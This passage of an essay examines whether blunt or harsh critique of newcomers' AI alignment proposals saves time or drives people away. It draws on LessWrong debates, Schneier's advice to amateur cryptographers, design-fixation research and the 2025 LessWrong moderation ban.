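The formula treats yes and no alike, though, which is a problem for blunt critics. A critic who rejects 95 of every 100 proposals conveys only about 0.29 bits per verdict, and one who rejects all of them conveys none. Since builder-breaker rejects nearly everything, a newcomer should already largely expect to hear "this fails," and nearly everything worth knowing is in the reasons. The argument therefore counts against a bare "known bad idea" as well as against empty praise.

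In a 2022 review of other researchers' alignment plans, Nate Soares asked whether each one dealt with what he calls the sharp left turn, when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. He wrote that one proposer was "just failing to engage with this hard problem" and that another plan was "assuming its way clean out of reality." But a plan could pass this test even if he doubted it would succeed. He wrote "hooray" for one such proposal, by Wentworth, because he thought it attacked the real problem.

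Before giving any verdicts, Soares called everyone whose plans he discussed "highly commendable," warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them, and apologised to anyone he had misrepresented. His review is a good example of blunt feedback without much harshness, although most of the people he criticised were established researchers who could answer back.

Some defenders of blunt feedback think that whether a criticism is correct matters much more than who makes it or how politely. In *Critic Contributions Are Logically Irrelevant* (2025), Zack M. Davis describes a mathematical mistake he made in a post. He had measured the size of a function by its largest absolute value, forgetting that this would make the size of some continuous functions infinite, and a commenter corrected him. Davis says the comment would have been worth just as much if it had come from a program typing random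 characters. He is answering people who dislike criticism from those who rarely write posts, but his argument implies that an unpleasant critic's correction is worth reading too.

Davis could quickly confirm that he was mistaken, but an objection to an alignment proposal can rarely be checked so quickly. Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's chief moderator, replied that outside the most technical subjects, criticism takes little effort to produce, is often mistaken and is hard to evaluate, so a critical comment is usually a request for a long conversation. Davis had already conceded that people who can't tell good advice from bad have a reason to consider who is giving it, and most newcomers are in that position. An experienced writer may be better placed to benefit from a relentless critic. When LessWrong banned one such critic, a defender wrote in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* that the critic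 was the person to have nearby "when I'm worried that I might be fooling myself."

### Learning to find the holes

In most fields, people with bad ideas eventually find out without a critic, because the machine breaks or nobody buys the product. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky describes this as a life cycle in which an optimistic young scientist ignores the cynical veterans, discovers that the problem is hard, and becomes a cynical veteran too. He thinks this won't work for alignment, because the first major failure could kill everyone before anybody learned from it, so he wants newcomers to become veterans "right away." On this view, a blunt critic helps newcomers by telling them early, and relatively painlessly, that their ideas won't work.

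The argument depends on there being no failures to learn from before a catastrophe. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* replied that many alignment researchers expect plenty of early evidence of misalignment, and possibly a series of smaller disasters, before any AI system could destroy the world. If they are right, newcomers could learn from experiments and other people's accidents, and rely less on a veteran's predictions.

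Yudkowsky doesn't want veterans to have to find the flaws in other people's proposals forever. He complains that people treat it as their job to propose solutions and somebody else's to prove them wrong, and says that in a world likely to survive, they would take responsibility for finding the flaws in their own plans. But he also says he doesn't know how to train other people to notice such problems unprompted. Since he had been pointing out flaws for many years, his experience gives little support to the idea that criticism teaches people to criticise themselves.

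Wentworth is more hopeful, but he relies less on expert verdicts than the title of his essay suggests. When Radford Neal worried that newcomers would get used to a mentor's dismissals and stop questioning them, Wentworth said he gave the people he mentored very little feedback on the ideas themselves because he didn't want them to defer to him. He prefers that newcomers look for holes in plans with their peers and hear from experts occasionally. He also thinks the exercise works only for people who aren't too attached to their plan, and that it helps to have a second or third approach ready. Many newcomers have only one idea, so they are badly prepared for this exercise.

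### A hundred newcomers

Combining Wentworth's estimates gives a rough figure for the time that early rejection could save. Of 100 newcomers from machine learning, 75 would propose using AI to help align AI. If early rejection saved each of them three years, the total would be 225 person-years, enough for 45 people to complete the five-year path.

That estimate is generous, because the three years are his guess for the median member of a small, selected group who had a summer of training rather than one discouraging reply. If a blunt reply saved six months on average, 75 short messages would still save 37.5 person-years.

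Both totals rest on the assumption that the idea is worthless. Suppose instead that it has a 5 percent chance of being right (all the probabilities here are invented), and that if it is right, 75 people working on it for three years would have a 50 percent chance of turning it into a working method. Rejecting all 75 then lowers the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. Wentworth told Pope that one or two people could carry on. If two stay, the other 73 still save 219 person-years, but two people are less likely to succeed than 75. In the table, their chance is 10 percent if the idea is right.

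| Chance that the idea is right | Chance of success lost if all 75 stop | Chance of success lost if two carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | None |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 5% | 2.5 points | 2 points |
| 20% | 10 points | 8 points |

Even when failure could kill everyone, giving up 2.5 points may be justified, because the 225 person-years would presumably go to other alignment work, which also has some chance of success. In the 5 percent case, rejecting all 75 is the better choice only if those years add more than 2.5 points elsewhere. The case for early rejection therefore depends partly on whether critics have something better to suggest. Wentworth himself became less confident about the field's progress, writing in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that his hope of seeing it settle on a shared approach and advance much faster was "basically dead."

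The estimate for the two who stay also matters. If the idea needs a clever insight more than it needs many people, two people might have a 40 percent chance of making it work, and in the 5 percent case only half a percentage point would be lost. Wentworth's compromise would then keep most of the idea's chance of success with only two people working on it. But a stock reply gives all 75 newcomers the same reason to leave, and nobody chooses who should stay, so the two who carry on may be the two who paid least attention to the critic.

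## Whether to study known failures before proposing anything

Newcomers who know why the standard ideas fail are less likely to propose one of them, so some experienced researchers tell newcomers to study past failures before they suggest anything. Others think this is bad advice, because people who begin by reading everyone else's ideas may find it harder to have their own.

### Break first, design later

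Cryptographers were telling newcomers to study known failures first almost thirty years ago. In his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Bruce Schneier (1998) addressed a memo to amateurs who had just invented a cipher (a method of scrambling messages) and wanted well-known cryptographers to look at it. He saw about two of these ciphers a week and thought the odds of any of them being secure were slim.

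Schneier argued that anyone, however clueless, can create a cipher that they can't break themselves. The inventor's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the cipher is secure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 new cipher in 100 is secure and that an amateur overlooks the flaw in 95 percent of insecure ones. When the amateur fails to break their own cipher, the chance that it's secure rises only from 1 percent to about 1.05 percent. If an expert who overlooks 20 percent of flaws also fails to break it, the chance rises to about 5 percent. Three such experts would have to fail independently before the chance exceeded 50 percent.

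Schneier told amateurs to start by breaking other people's ciphers, first practising on ones already broken, "without peeking at the answers," then breaking a new one and publishing the result. Most conferences turned away designs from unknown people but accepted papers that broke existing ciphers, so publishing a break was also a way to become known. He said anyone could have designed something like Twofish, his own team's cipher, and that its strength came from more than 1,000 hours of analysis by people experienced in breaking other designs.

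The memo also includes a story about an amateur who kept bringing a cipher to one of Schneier's friends. Each time the friend broke it, the amateur fixed it and came back. Eventually the friend put three envelopes on the table, each containing a different attack on the cipher. He told the amateur to take one and not to come back without having discovered the other two attacks. The amateur "was never heard from again." Schneier seems to present this as a good solution for a fed-up expert. It saved the expert's time, but nobody knows whether the amateur learned to break ciphers or just gave up.

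Arbital similarly advises newcomers to alignment to look over the standard difficulties and the flaws in earlier proposals. It suggests that they point out a clear flaw in a proposal that other people are already criticising. Most proposals fail, so someone who tries to show that one is broken is probably starting from a true premise, unlike someone who tries to show that their own idea solves everything.

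Newcomers who do propose something should make it precise enough that, if it's wrong, somebody could "shoot it down today" instead of waiting 20 years. This would make alignment more like cryptography, where a working attack settles the argument because anyone can run it. Objections to alignment proposals usually describe what a future system might do, so nobody can test them by running them.

It's also harder to find something to practise on in alignment than in cryptography. A commenter on the Arbital page asked which proposal a newcomer should look for flaws in, since MIRI's existing results seemed only loosely related to safety. The answer was "utility indifference," the attempt to exactly balance incentives around an AI's off switch. That's a reasonable exercise, but Schneier's readers had a literature of broken ciphers to work through.

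The same commenter doubted that newcomers should have to adopt the field's existing list of problems. The commenter imagined a group that thinks of AI safety as a list of things a robot might do, such as injuring or offending someone. A visitor tells the group it needs a better theory of logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts nobody has proved yet) and lays out a long research agenda. The group tells the visitor to start with a subproblem, like stopping robots from injuring people. The commenter admitted the comparison was unfair, but wanted to show how an experienced machine learning researcher might feel when told to pick one of MIRI's subproblems.

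### Reading as a trap

Other people in the field warn newcomers against reading too much. *Leveling Up* (Orpheus16, 2023), a collection of advice for people with up to two years of experience in alignment research, gives first place to a list of seven traps that Orpheus16 and Thomas Larsen wrote in 2022. The first trap is the belief that newcomers have to catch up on the literature before they can contribute ideas. Orpheus16 and Larsen think many people find it easier to come up with certain kinds of ideas before they have read everything, because reading makes it harder to ignore how other people think about the problem.

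They also tell newcomers to "try to solve the whole alignment problem," which the title of the Arbital page advises against in almost the same words. But they expect the solutions to be bad, and want newcomers to find out which obstacles all their ideas run into by both building proposals and trying to break them. Arbital's warning is mostly about people who skip the breaking.

Orpheus16 and Larsen add that a newcomer can overcorrect for any of the seven traps. One commenter wasn't sure about the original advice either, and asked how they knew it would produce a productive field rather than people who vaguely resemble the researchers everyone already admires. The commenter pointed out that nobody is close to solving alignment, so nobody knows how useful it is to be able to discuss the existing research. The commenter also thought that innovations tend to come from people with a broad education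 that takes years to acquire, which is an argument for a lot of study, though not necessarily of other people's failed alignment proposals.

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* goes further than the list of traps. MIRI wrote it for MIRIx groups, small local groups that meet to work on alignment, and says it drew on its own experience of why research groups succeed or fail. The guide tells readers not to treat research as "study, then contribute," because there will always be more to read and it's hard to know in advance how much is enough, so people can hesitate forever. It advises them to start from whatever confuses them and go back to papers when a question requires it. Even if they are sure their first five ideas will be wrong, it says they should write them down and try to make them work, to see what goes wrong.

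The guide also says that criticism should wait until there's a firm proposal that seems to make sense, at which point "it's open season." Before that, while someone is still trying to explain an idea, the listener should restate it, ask which of two possible meanings is intended, and look for the intuition behind it, even if the stated version has a fatal flaw. A researcher who replies "known bad idea" within the hour has usually skipped this stage. The objection may be correct about what the newcomer managed to put into words but still miss the intuition behind it.

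It seems odd that MIRI published this, because the commenter on the Arbital page had treated that page as typical of how MIRI talks to outsiders. Most of the conflict comes from the difference in audience. The field guide is for three or four people at a whiteboard who have agreed to spend the afternoon on each other's half-formed ideas, whereas the Arbital page is for a stranger who wants a busy researcher's attention. Schneier's memo is likewise for amateurs who want experts to look at their work. It sets seven conditions for getting that attention, though amateurs can still invent ciphers without meeting them. The conditions include using standard notation and showing why the cipher resists every major known attack, which Schneier expected to take months.

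More recent guidance comes from Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 50 people, according to a podcast by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), he advises newcomers to spend at most a month learning the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, with at least an hour of review after each project. He says academic types often spend months reading papers before they write any code, and tells them not to.

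Nanda suggests, though, that newcomers leave idea generation until later and first borrow a project, either from a mentor or by extending a published paper. When a reader asked how a beginner could tell whether a question was new or its answer was already obvious, he recommended "just not caring" at first. He warns that novices often become confident in their research ideas well before they learn not to be confident in bad ones. But he thinks it's often good for them to pursue, once or twice, an idea they're convinced is going to be "epic" and discover that they were wrong.

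Trying ideas before studying known failures works well in interpretability because experiments on the model can rule out most of the bad ones. Nanda wants people to make a new plot every few minutes, and to change approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. A newcomer with a plan for controlling an AI system that doesn't exist yet could work on it for a year without any experimental result that would make them stop, so they have a greater need for a critic, or at least a list of known problems.

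### A flaw in the objection

How newcomers learn the standard objections may matter. In a comment on Wentworth's essay about bad ideas, Radford Neal imagined a newcomer who suggests idea A and hears from a mentor that it won't work because of X, then suggests B and hears that it won't work because of Y, and so on until they reach idea Q, which nobody has thought of before. Q may be what the field needs, but it's also possible that Y is a bad objection and the field needs someone to notice that B works. Neal thought newcomers would find it easier to question an objection, and keep trying to make B work, if they had read the objection in a paper than if they had heard it from a mentor.

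This favours the linked stock reply, which a newcomer can argue with in private. It doesn't help much with GeneSmith's objection in the same thread that an error in received wisdom becomes harder to discover once a researcher has heard a plausible explanation that covers it up. A paper can supply that explanation as easily as a mentor can, and probably in a more polished form. Wentworth referred GeneSmith to his own answer to Neal about working with peers, and GeneSmith was satisfied. But that answer also recommends that newcomers read experienced researchers' lists of problems along the way, so they would still meet the standard explanations early.

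GeneSmith thought the risk might be acceptable if enough smart people kept working without the accelerated training. Suppose one standard objection is wrong and 50 newcomers think about it independently. Someone who has read the usual explanation has a 1 percent chance of noticing the error, and someone who hasn't has a 5 percent chance (again, the numbers are invented). If all 50 read first, the chance that anyone notices is about 39 percent. If 10 of them try their own ideas first, it rises to 60 percent, and if all 50 do, to 92 percent. The field would get a good part of the benefit from just those 10, while the other 40 avoided reinventing things. GeneSmith worried that this minority wouldn't exist, because the most talented students would all compete for places on the fast track.

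Jan Kulveit thought that something like this had already happened. In Wentworth's summer training, participants practised predicting what he or Yudkowsky would say about a plan, so that they could later consult an imaginary version of either man. Kulveit suspected that alignment research had, on average, suffered from too many people having an imaginary Yudkowsky who pushed them to think in a crude version of his terms. Wentworth said he had designed the exercise to keep his views separate from the participants' own. As evidence, he mentioned conversations in which he disagreed with a participant, who replied that their imaginary Wentworth had said the same thing. This shows that participants could predict his views and still disagree, but not that they had stopped using his concepts, and Wentworth granted that it wasn't quite direct evidence on that point.

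A later commenter, who claimed to be fairly senior in another discipline, said that outsiders lack experts' false beliefs as well as their true ones. In a rigorous field most of what experts believe is true, so ignorance is usually a handicap. But in a very young field, where nobody knows which ideas will be fruitful, insiders tend to share the same concepts and methods and explore the same small set of ideas. The commenter, who admitted to wanting an invitation, suggested small workshops where established people from other disciplines would meet alignment experts and find out in a few days whether they had anything to offer.

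### Designers who copy the flaws

Psychologists and engineers have tested whether seeing earlier solutions narrows people's ideas, an effect they call design fixation. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) describes the original experiments, which Jansson and Smith published in 1991. Student designers worked alone on problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Some also received a picture of an existing solution, in which the experimenters had deliberately included bad features, such as ones that contradicted the instructions. The students who saw the picture tended to repeat its features, including the bad ones, even when told to avoid particular features.

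This is fairly close to what happens when a newcomer reads about a failed proposal and why it failed. Suppose the engineer with the approval panel had first read about a scheme in which people judge a debate between two AI systems, and learned that the more persuasive system might win even when it was wrong. They might then design something that looks different but still depends on people judging what an AI tells them. Warnings may help, but the evidence is mixed. Chrysikou and Weisberg found that telling designers what was wrong with an example wasn't enough, but telling them not to repeat the flaws worked. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 teams of master's students, and the teams who had learned about fixation beforehand copied less than the control group. This is encouraging, but 12 teams are too few for a firm result.

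Examples also have benefits. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, and more of their ideas resembled the example. But their ideas were more novel than those of people who saw no examples, and people who copied more tended to produce better solutions. The benefits were greater when people saw fewer and less common examples. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example leads people to search one remote area deeply instead of moving between familiar ones.

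This evidence partly supports both camps: the narrower range of ideas supports Orpheus16 and Larsen, and the better quality supports those who recommend reading. What newcomers read also matters. A catalogue of the most popular failed proposals gives them many common examples, which is roughly the opposite of what worked best in the design studies. They might learn more from one obscure proposal and a detailed account of where it failed.

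Skipping the reading doesn't guarantee varied ideas, though, as Wentworth's estimate for newcomers from machine learning suggests. Purcell and colleagues may have found part of the reason when they repeated the fixation experiments. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, they saw fixation only when the example used principles from the designer's own area of expertise. A machine learning engineer who has read nothing about alignment has still seen thousands of examples of problems solved by training another model. For that engineer, reading about an approach from outside machine learning might widen the range of ideas they consider.

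There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these experiments. In *Where next for research*, a report on a workshop of specialists, Crilly and Cardoso say that fixation researchers have rarely criticized their own methods, that most of the research covers only the early stages of designing physical products, and that fixation may be quite rare. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 similar experiments, found that methods and results varied greatly. Designing coffee cups is also very different from working on alignment. A student can think of several adequate cups in one session, and the experimenters know which features are bad, whereas in alignment a feature that critics consider fatal may turn out to be the useful part.

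### What to do first

Jansson and Smith compared people who saw an example with people who didn't, so their results don't show what happens when someone sketches an idea before seeing the example. Still, if seeing examples narrows the range of ideas, it makes sense to write some ideas down first. The engineer could do this in an afternoon, sketching the panel idea and two alternatives.

The two camps mostly agree that newcomers should think about the problem before proposing solutions, which is different from reading other people's solutions. Arbital cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who reported that people find better solutions when they discuss a problem as thoroughly as possible before discussing answers, and that they are more likely to skip this step when the problem is hard. The field guide's procedure also starts with a list of questions. The engineer doesn't need to have read about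 any failed schemes to begin by asking how a panel would find out that a description was false.

When the engineer does turn to known failures, following Schneier's rule about not peeking seems better than just reading the list. They would read a proposal, try to break it, and only then look up the standard objection. If they find the same flaw, they have practised the skill that critics want them to have. If they find a different one, or can't see why the standard objection is fatal, they have a question worth asking, and they may even be the person Neal was hoping for. Reading the proposal and the objection together would be faster, but they wouldn't learn whether they could have found the objection themselves.

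The engineer should study known failures before sending the idea to a researcher, because it will then take up someone else's time too. By that point, it's fair to expect the engineer to have checked whether the idea is one of the eight on AISafety.info.

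## The case that harsh critique teaches people to stop proposing

Some newcomers study the known failures, find that their idea isn't among them, and still never send it to anyone. Opponents of harsh critique think this is common, and that much of the damage happens to people who never received a harsh reply but saw someone else get one.

### Readers who kept quiet

A 2022 discussion contains the clearest description of how harsh critique might teach people to stop proposing ideas. Yudkowsky had just published *AGI Ruin*, and Paul Christiano had answered with a long list of agreements and disagreements. A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment commented that he had already written down his own disagreements in private, and that many matched Christiano's. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked. He wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did,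 and said that anyone who thought they had a solution should talk.

A reader called concernedcitizen64 told Yudkowsky that he had a blind spot about his own position. The reader said that when a respected leader writes an angry post about how useless everyone else's attempts are, people "stop proposing action plans" because they don't want to add noise or look stupid. Yudkowsky found this inconsistent, since someone who felt that way would be unlikely to write a list of disagreements with him. He worried that people who kept such lists private also expected hostility from others. Another reader agreed, but blamed him for setting the example. This reader, a layperson with questions, vowed never to post them on LessWrong. They quoted the opening of an answer Yudkowsky had given in April 2022, "As a minor token of how much you're missing," and expected a similar reply from him or from somebody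 who had learned from him.

The same reader explained how good ideas could disappear along with bad ones. If Yudkowsky complains that people with low-quality ideas are overwhelming the field, someone with a useful idea doesn't know whether he means them. Suppose 100 readers each have an idea, 10 of which are good, and a critic truthfully announces that 90 percent of newcomers' ideas are worthless. Readers with no other way to judge should each conclude that their own idea is probably worthless, so the 10 with good ideas will conclude this too. If the critic had explained what was wrong with the usual ideas, those 10 might have noticed that the explanation didn't apply to theirs.

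People may also hold back some opinions more than others. One commenter thought that ideas that disagreed with Yudkowsky had to be much better to get a hearing on LessWrong, and that people therefore filtered their disagreements more strictly than their agreements. If so, the forum loses ideas and looks more united than it is. In a separate discussion, a user described a "mental simulation" in which people there considered it morally wrong to suggest that alignment might be relatively easy. The user didn't know whether the simulation was accurate, but posted anyway.

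Not everyone reacts to harshness by keeping quiet. One researcher in the 2022 thread treated "everyone's ideas are awful" as another claim to evaluate, and tried to ignore worries about looking foolish. When somebody objected that people do care about status, the researcher agreed and said the approach was meant to help a person think independently, not to fix the forum. Another commenter wanted Yudkowsky to be the first to judge their plan because he was so blunt. They found him easier to trust because he obviously wasn't trying to seem professional or impressive.

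At least five people in the thread explained why they had kept their own views private, and only the layperson gave hostility as the main reason. The graduate student's main reason was the effort of turning private notes into a proper post, followed by the fear that people would dismiss him as a "self-impressed newcomer" while he was trying to start a career in the field, and then the expectation that somebody better known would write a better rebuttal. A self-described lurker was mostly trying to learn, and guessed that ordinary reasons for not publishing mattered more than fear of high-status people. Someone else thought their disagreements wouldn't make sense until they had explained an unfamiliar theory of how values form. The fifth had become reluctant to post at all after posting some half-baked ideas that had "mostly been ignored," a problem that politer criticism wouldn't have fixed.

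The timing of the student's comment is also inconclusive. He revealed his disagreements only after Christiano had gone first. He may have been afraid, or he may have found it easier to comment once Christiano had done most of the writing, since he then only had to say which points were on both lists.

### Why the newest ideas may suffer most

DirectedEvolution makes a more general argument in *The direction I’d like to see LW moving in as a community*. Fresh ideas are easier to criticise than established ones, because nobody has spent much time on their wording, evidence or details. Criticism also discourages new thinkers more than established ones. DirectedEvolution concludes that the ideas that survive will tend to have champions who don't listen to criticism. That conclusion is a claim about which people stay, and it needs its own evidence. But the point about fresh ideas is convincing.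 The engineer's first sketch of an approval panel has gaps that somebody who had defended a similar scheme for five years would have filled, so having more gaps doesn't necessarily make it the worse idea.

DirectedEvolution wants readers to give new ideas "developmentally-appropriate criticism." Readers would assume that every post contains the core of a good idea, praise it effusively, and ask for examples and predictions as though the author were an expert. They would spend more time on the parts that seem right but vague than on the parts that seem wrong. One reader worried about letting in crackpots, and suggested that authors label their posts on a scale from "just thinking aloud" to "nitpicking welcome." The labels seem more useful than praise given to every author. Another reader asked for links to comments that gave this kind of criticism well. DirectedEvolution replied, "I don't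 want to take the time to do what you've requested," and gave some hypothetical examples. The request was polite, but fulfilling it would have taken much longer than the one sentence it took to ask.

Duncan Sabien's *Killing Socrates* is mostly about this difference in effort. His Socrates wins every argument by asking other people to define their terms and never defending a position himself. Sabien thinks a community needs one or two people like that, but that if most members imitate them, the people who build things get too little reward for their effort and leave. He thinks readers should help finish a half-baked idea, but that many react as if someone were trying to poison them.

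Sabien quotes Vaniver, a LessWrong user who remembers a time when the site had little new material. Some commenters thought they should be even harsher, so that authors would write better posts. Vaniver asked the authors what would get them to write more, and they said that harsh comments were a huge drawback to posting. The commenter they complained about most often didn't write posts. This is better evidence than most, because Vaniver went looking for people who weren't writing instead of waiting for them to complain. But Vaniver doesn't say how many authors gave this answer, or how many gave a different one.

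Sabien expects each departure to make others more likely, because the remaining authors receive more criticism. Suppose 50 authors each write one post a month and critics write 200 critical comments, so that each post gets 4. If the 10 most sensitive authors leave, the others get 5 each. If 10 more leave because of that, the remaining 30 get nearly 7. This assumes that critics keep writing 200 comments, although they might write fewer when there are fewer posts. Sabien thinks a steady supply of newcomers, such as people worried about AI, can slow this process but not reverse it, especially if the newcomers copy the critics.

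An anonymous user reposted Sabien's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and said they had more or less stopped posting on both sites for the reasons he gives. One reader described typing a rough premise, feeling sure someone would reply "actually, this is false", and closing the draft. The anonymous user also guessed that for every well-known departure, tens to more than 100 people leave without saying anything. They gave no evidence for this figure, and it would be hard to find any.

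Harsh critique can also affect newcomers who keep proposing. Kulveit's worry about people who carry around a crude imaginary Yudkowsky applies to those who stay but learn to propose only what this imagined critic would approve of. Another LessWrong commenter described a loop in which research counts as good if high-status researchers think so, and people gain status by doing that kind of research. A field caught in this loop could produce as many proposals as before but with much less variety, and counting posts would not reveal the loss. The commenter suggested competitions in which assessors compare two anonymised proposals point by point.

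### The LessWrong ban

In August 2025, Habryka banned a long-standing critical commenter from LessWrong for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, he says he had spent around 100 hours almost every year for about seven years trying to change how this person commented. When he asked people about the site's culture, more than half the time they gave him one of two descriptions, both of which he thinks are right. Some valued LessWrong because it forces people to get their arguments together. Others found it unrewarding to work hard on a post and then have commenters tear apart some minor point and imply that the author was stupid.

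He describes a typical sequence. The critic asks a question or makes a comment that seems to accuse the author of something without saying so. The author writes a long answer, which the critic dismisses as inadequate. After another round, somebody asks what standard the author has failed to meet, and the critic says they are only discussing the ideas. The author gives up, feels that many people on the site hate them, and probably doesn't post again.

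Much of this depends on how the work is divided between critic and author. Habryka guesses that an acceptable answer takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. At that rate, an author who gets five comments that each took 10 minutes to write needs more than four hours to answer them. The critic can leave at any point without anyone minding, but authors usually feel obliged to respond. Online, a critic can keep asking questions with easy answers indefinitely, whereas in a university seminar they would lose respect and others would soon tell them to interrupt less.

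Habryka also thinks authors misread the votes. Many people vote on the first comment in a thread, but by about the third reply nearly all the votes come from moderators and a few highly active users. An author whose replies keep losing points may conclude that the whole site disapproves, when hardly anyone is still reading. Newcomers are probably more likely to make this mistake than people who know how the site works.

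Habryka describes two ways for an online community to go wrong. In one, which he names after LinkedIn, people protect each other's reputations and nobody says anything negative. In the other, people sneer at ideas without saying what is wrong with them, fewer members offer anything new, and the site quietly dies. He credits the commenter with helping LessWrong avoid the first, but considers the second the greater danger.

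*Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, a reply from May 2026, argues that the two descriptions of LessWrong can't be separated, because a forum can force people to get their arguments together only if commenters point out everything that is wrong, including things the author considers unimportant. It also points out that the people who found posting unrewarding didn't say the critics were mistaken. But Habryka comes close to saying so in his summary when he complains of threads that go wrong after "some extremely confident assumption about what you intended to say."

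One of the disputed examples is a comment on Benjamin Hoffman's post about how to explain things, which used yeast as an illustration. The commenter put two of Hoffman's remarks about conventional teaching side by side, one about its lack of connection to ordinary life and one about the skills in time-travel stories, and added only "Hm." Habryka cites it as the kind of comment that reads like an accusation. According to the reply, it made a real point, that fantasy fiction is a poor model for teaching practical skills. Later in the discussion, Hoffman said his post would let a reader make cider, and the commenter linked to instructions warning that simple methods give poor results. "Arguing is not a punishment!" says the reply, which criticizes Habryka for never considering whether the commenter's objection was correct.

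Both of them could be right about the comment. It may have contained a good objection and still left Hoffman guessing what the critic thought he had done wrong. If the critic had written the objection out in full, Hoffman would have faced the same argument with less guesswork.

The reply gives two other reasons to oppose the ban. The first is that it's irrational to infer from one person's persistent questions that many people hate you. That's true, but someone who makes this mistake may still leave, and Habryka's point about votes explains why they might make it. The second is that authors could already block individual users from their own posts, a milder remedy that lets everyone else keep hearing from the critic. Blocking seems a good option for regular authors, but it does less for newcomers, who may leave after their first bad thread, and nothing for people who decided not to post after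 reading someone else's thread.

The reply is by a friend of the commenter who has published over 100 posts on LessWrong. The friend describes emailing him about a passage that readers had misunderstood, and defending a clever analogy through several rounds of his objections. The friend eventually cut the analogy and thought the passage was clearer without it, though less fun to read. So at least one author benefited a great deal from this style of criticism. But that author had stayed for years, trusted the critic and had asked for his help. Habryka's dejected author is a composite drawn from many threads, so neither account shows how often people leave. Hoffman's post also had nothing to do with alignment, although newcomers with alignment proposals post on the same site and read the same comments.

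### An academic who stayed away

In 2026, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher, argued with Habryka on Twitter about how LessWrong treats outsiders. Hadfield-Menell's first example was an economist who had published a theoretical paper on alignment as a graduate student and then posted about it on LessWrong. The paper had the form "if x, then y." According to Hadfield-Menell, commenters kept telling the economist that x wasn't true, and nobody engaged with the theory. The economist asked him what the point of taking part was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell knows, never worked on alignment again.

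Habryka asked for a link so that people could judge for themselves. Hadfield-Menell wouldn't give one because it would identify the economist, and Habryka guessed that the story largely misrepresented what had happened. He thought LessWrong was unusually good at separating "if x, then y" from "x is true," but conceded that a post with few readers might have had bad luck. His request for the link was reasonable, but someone who has left a field after a bad experience has little reason to let people judge the thread again.

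Hadfield-Menell then described his own experience with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which he had helped to develop and which Wentworth reinvented as a beginner. Hadfield-Menell meant it as a precise language for discussing a class of alignment problems. People kept attacking it as a failed solution to the whole of alignment, and he says he tried many times to correct them. He guessed that at least four out of five professionally trained researchers who try to engage with LessWrong have a similar experience.

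Habryka thought it was absurd to say the community had dismissed the idea. He counted over 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it on LessWrong, and said he had spent more than 50 hours on it. If anything, he wished people had spent less time on it. He thought critics were responding to Stuart Russell, Hadfield-Menell's better-known co-author, who had publicly presented the approach as a solution. Hadfield-Menell replied that the paper made no such claim, and that he had been "collateral damage" in an attempt to police what Russell said in public.

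Habryka also asked whether Hadfield-Menell had ever explained any of this on LessWrong. He hadn't, but he had explained it in person to many people who used the site. He saw no reason to post where he had watched prominent members treat academics badly. Habryka thought this was an odd basis for a complaint about LessWrong, since he knew what happened in its comment sections and believed people there would have listened. He may be right that they would have, but he can't learn about people who decided not to comment by reading the comments.

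Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, partly supported both Hadfield-Menell and Habryka. He said Hadfield-Menell had explained the idea to him several times, starting around 2017, and Chan regretted never writing it up. He thought the misunderstanding had been widespread, and that MIRI was partly to blame because it had treated the work uncharitably. But he agreed with Habryka that LessWrong had discussed the approach at length, and that Hadfield-Menell had never tried to correct the record there.

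If Hadfield-Menell's account is accurate, the forum lost him as a participant, but he kept working on AI safety in universities. The economist's departure, if it happened as he describes, was a loss to both the forum and the field. It's less clear that either man faced harsh critique. Hadfield-Menell's main complaint was that people hadn't understood his work, which can happen even when critics are courteous.

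### Silence and loss of interest

The available testimony comes only from people who spoke up, so it probably omits newcomers who abandoned a draft and found another hobby. The layperson who vowed never to post questions on LessWrong made that vow while posting there. Hadfield-Menell had an academic career to fall back on, but the economist appears only in someone else's story.

But people who do blame harshness may be mistaken about why they left. Suppose 100 newcomers get a harsh reply to their first post, and 80 never return. If 70 of those 80 would have left anyway, because they were busy or had only one idea, the harsh replies drove away only 10. Yet all 80 could truthfully say that they received a harsh reply and stopped posting. Testimony can therefore exaggerate the harm to people who received harsh replies. It can also miss the harm to people who read those replies and never posted.

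Someone who has lost interest should have no unpublished drafts and no work appearing elsewhere. The graduate student had a private list and Hadfield-Menell had a research career, so neither had lost interest, although the student's main reason for not posting was the effort. For people who do post, a useful study would compare who returns after similar proposals receive a harsh rejection, a civil rejection or no reply. The no-reply group matters because of people like the commenter whose half-baked ideas went mostly unanswered. Researchers have measured how often newcomers return after a first rejection in other open communities, though not all of those communities involve proposing ideas.

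The effect on people who only watch is harder to measure. One commenter in the 2022 thread suggested a special place for "dumb potential solutions that will totally never work," reasoning that people who think their ideas are rubbish will post them only where rubbish is invited. The researcher who tried to ignore status disliked calling good-faith thinking "dumb." Another reader then opened a "Half-baked AI safety ideas thread" on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. If fear had been keeping people quiet, some who had never posted an idea before should have posted one there. But they might also have posted because a half-baked idea takes less work to write up. An anonymous thread with the usual standards would be a better test, because it would protect newcomers' reputations without saving them any effort.

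## What response newcomers usually get on the forums

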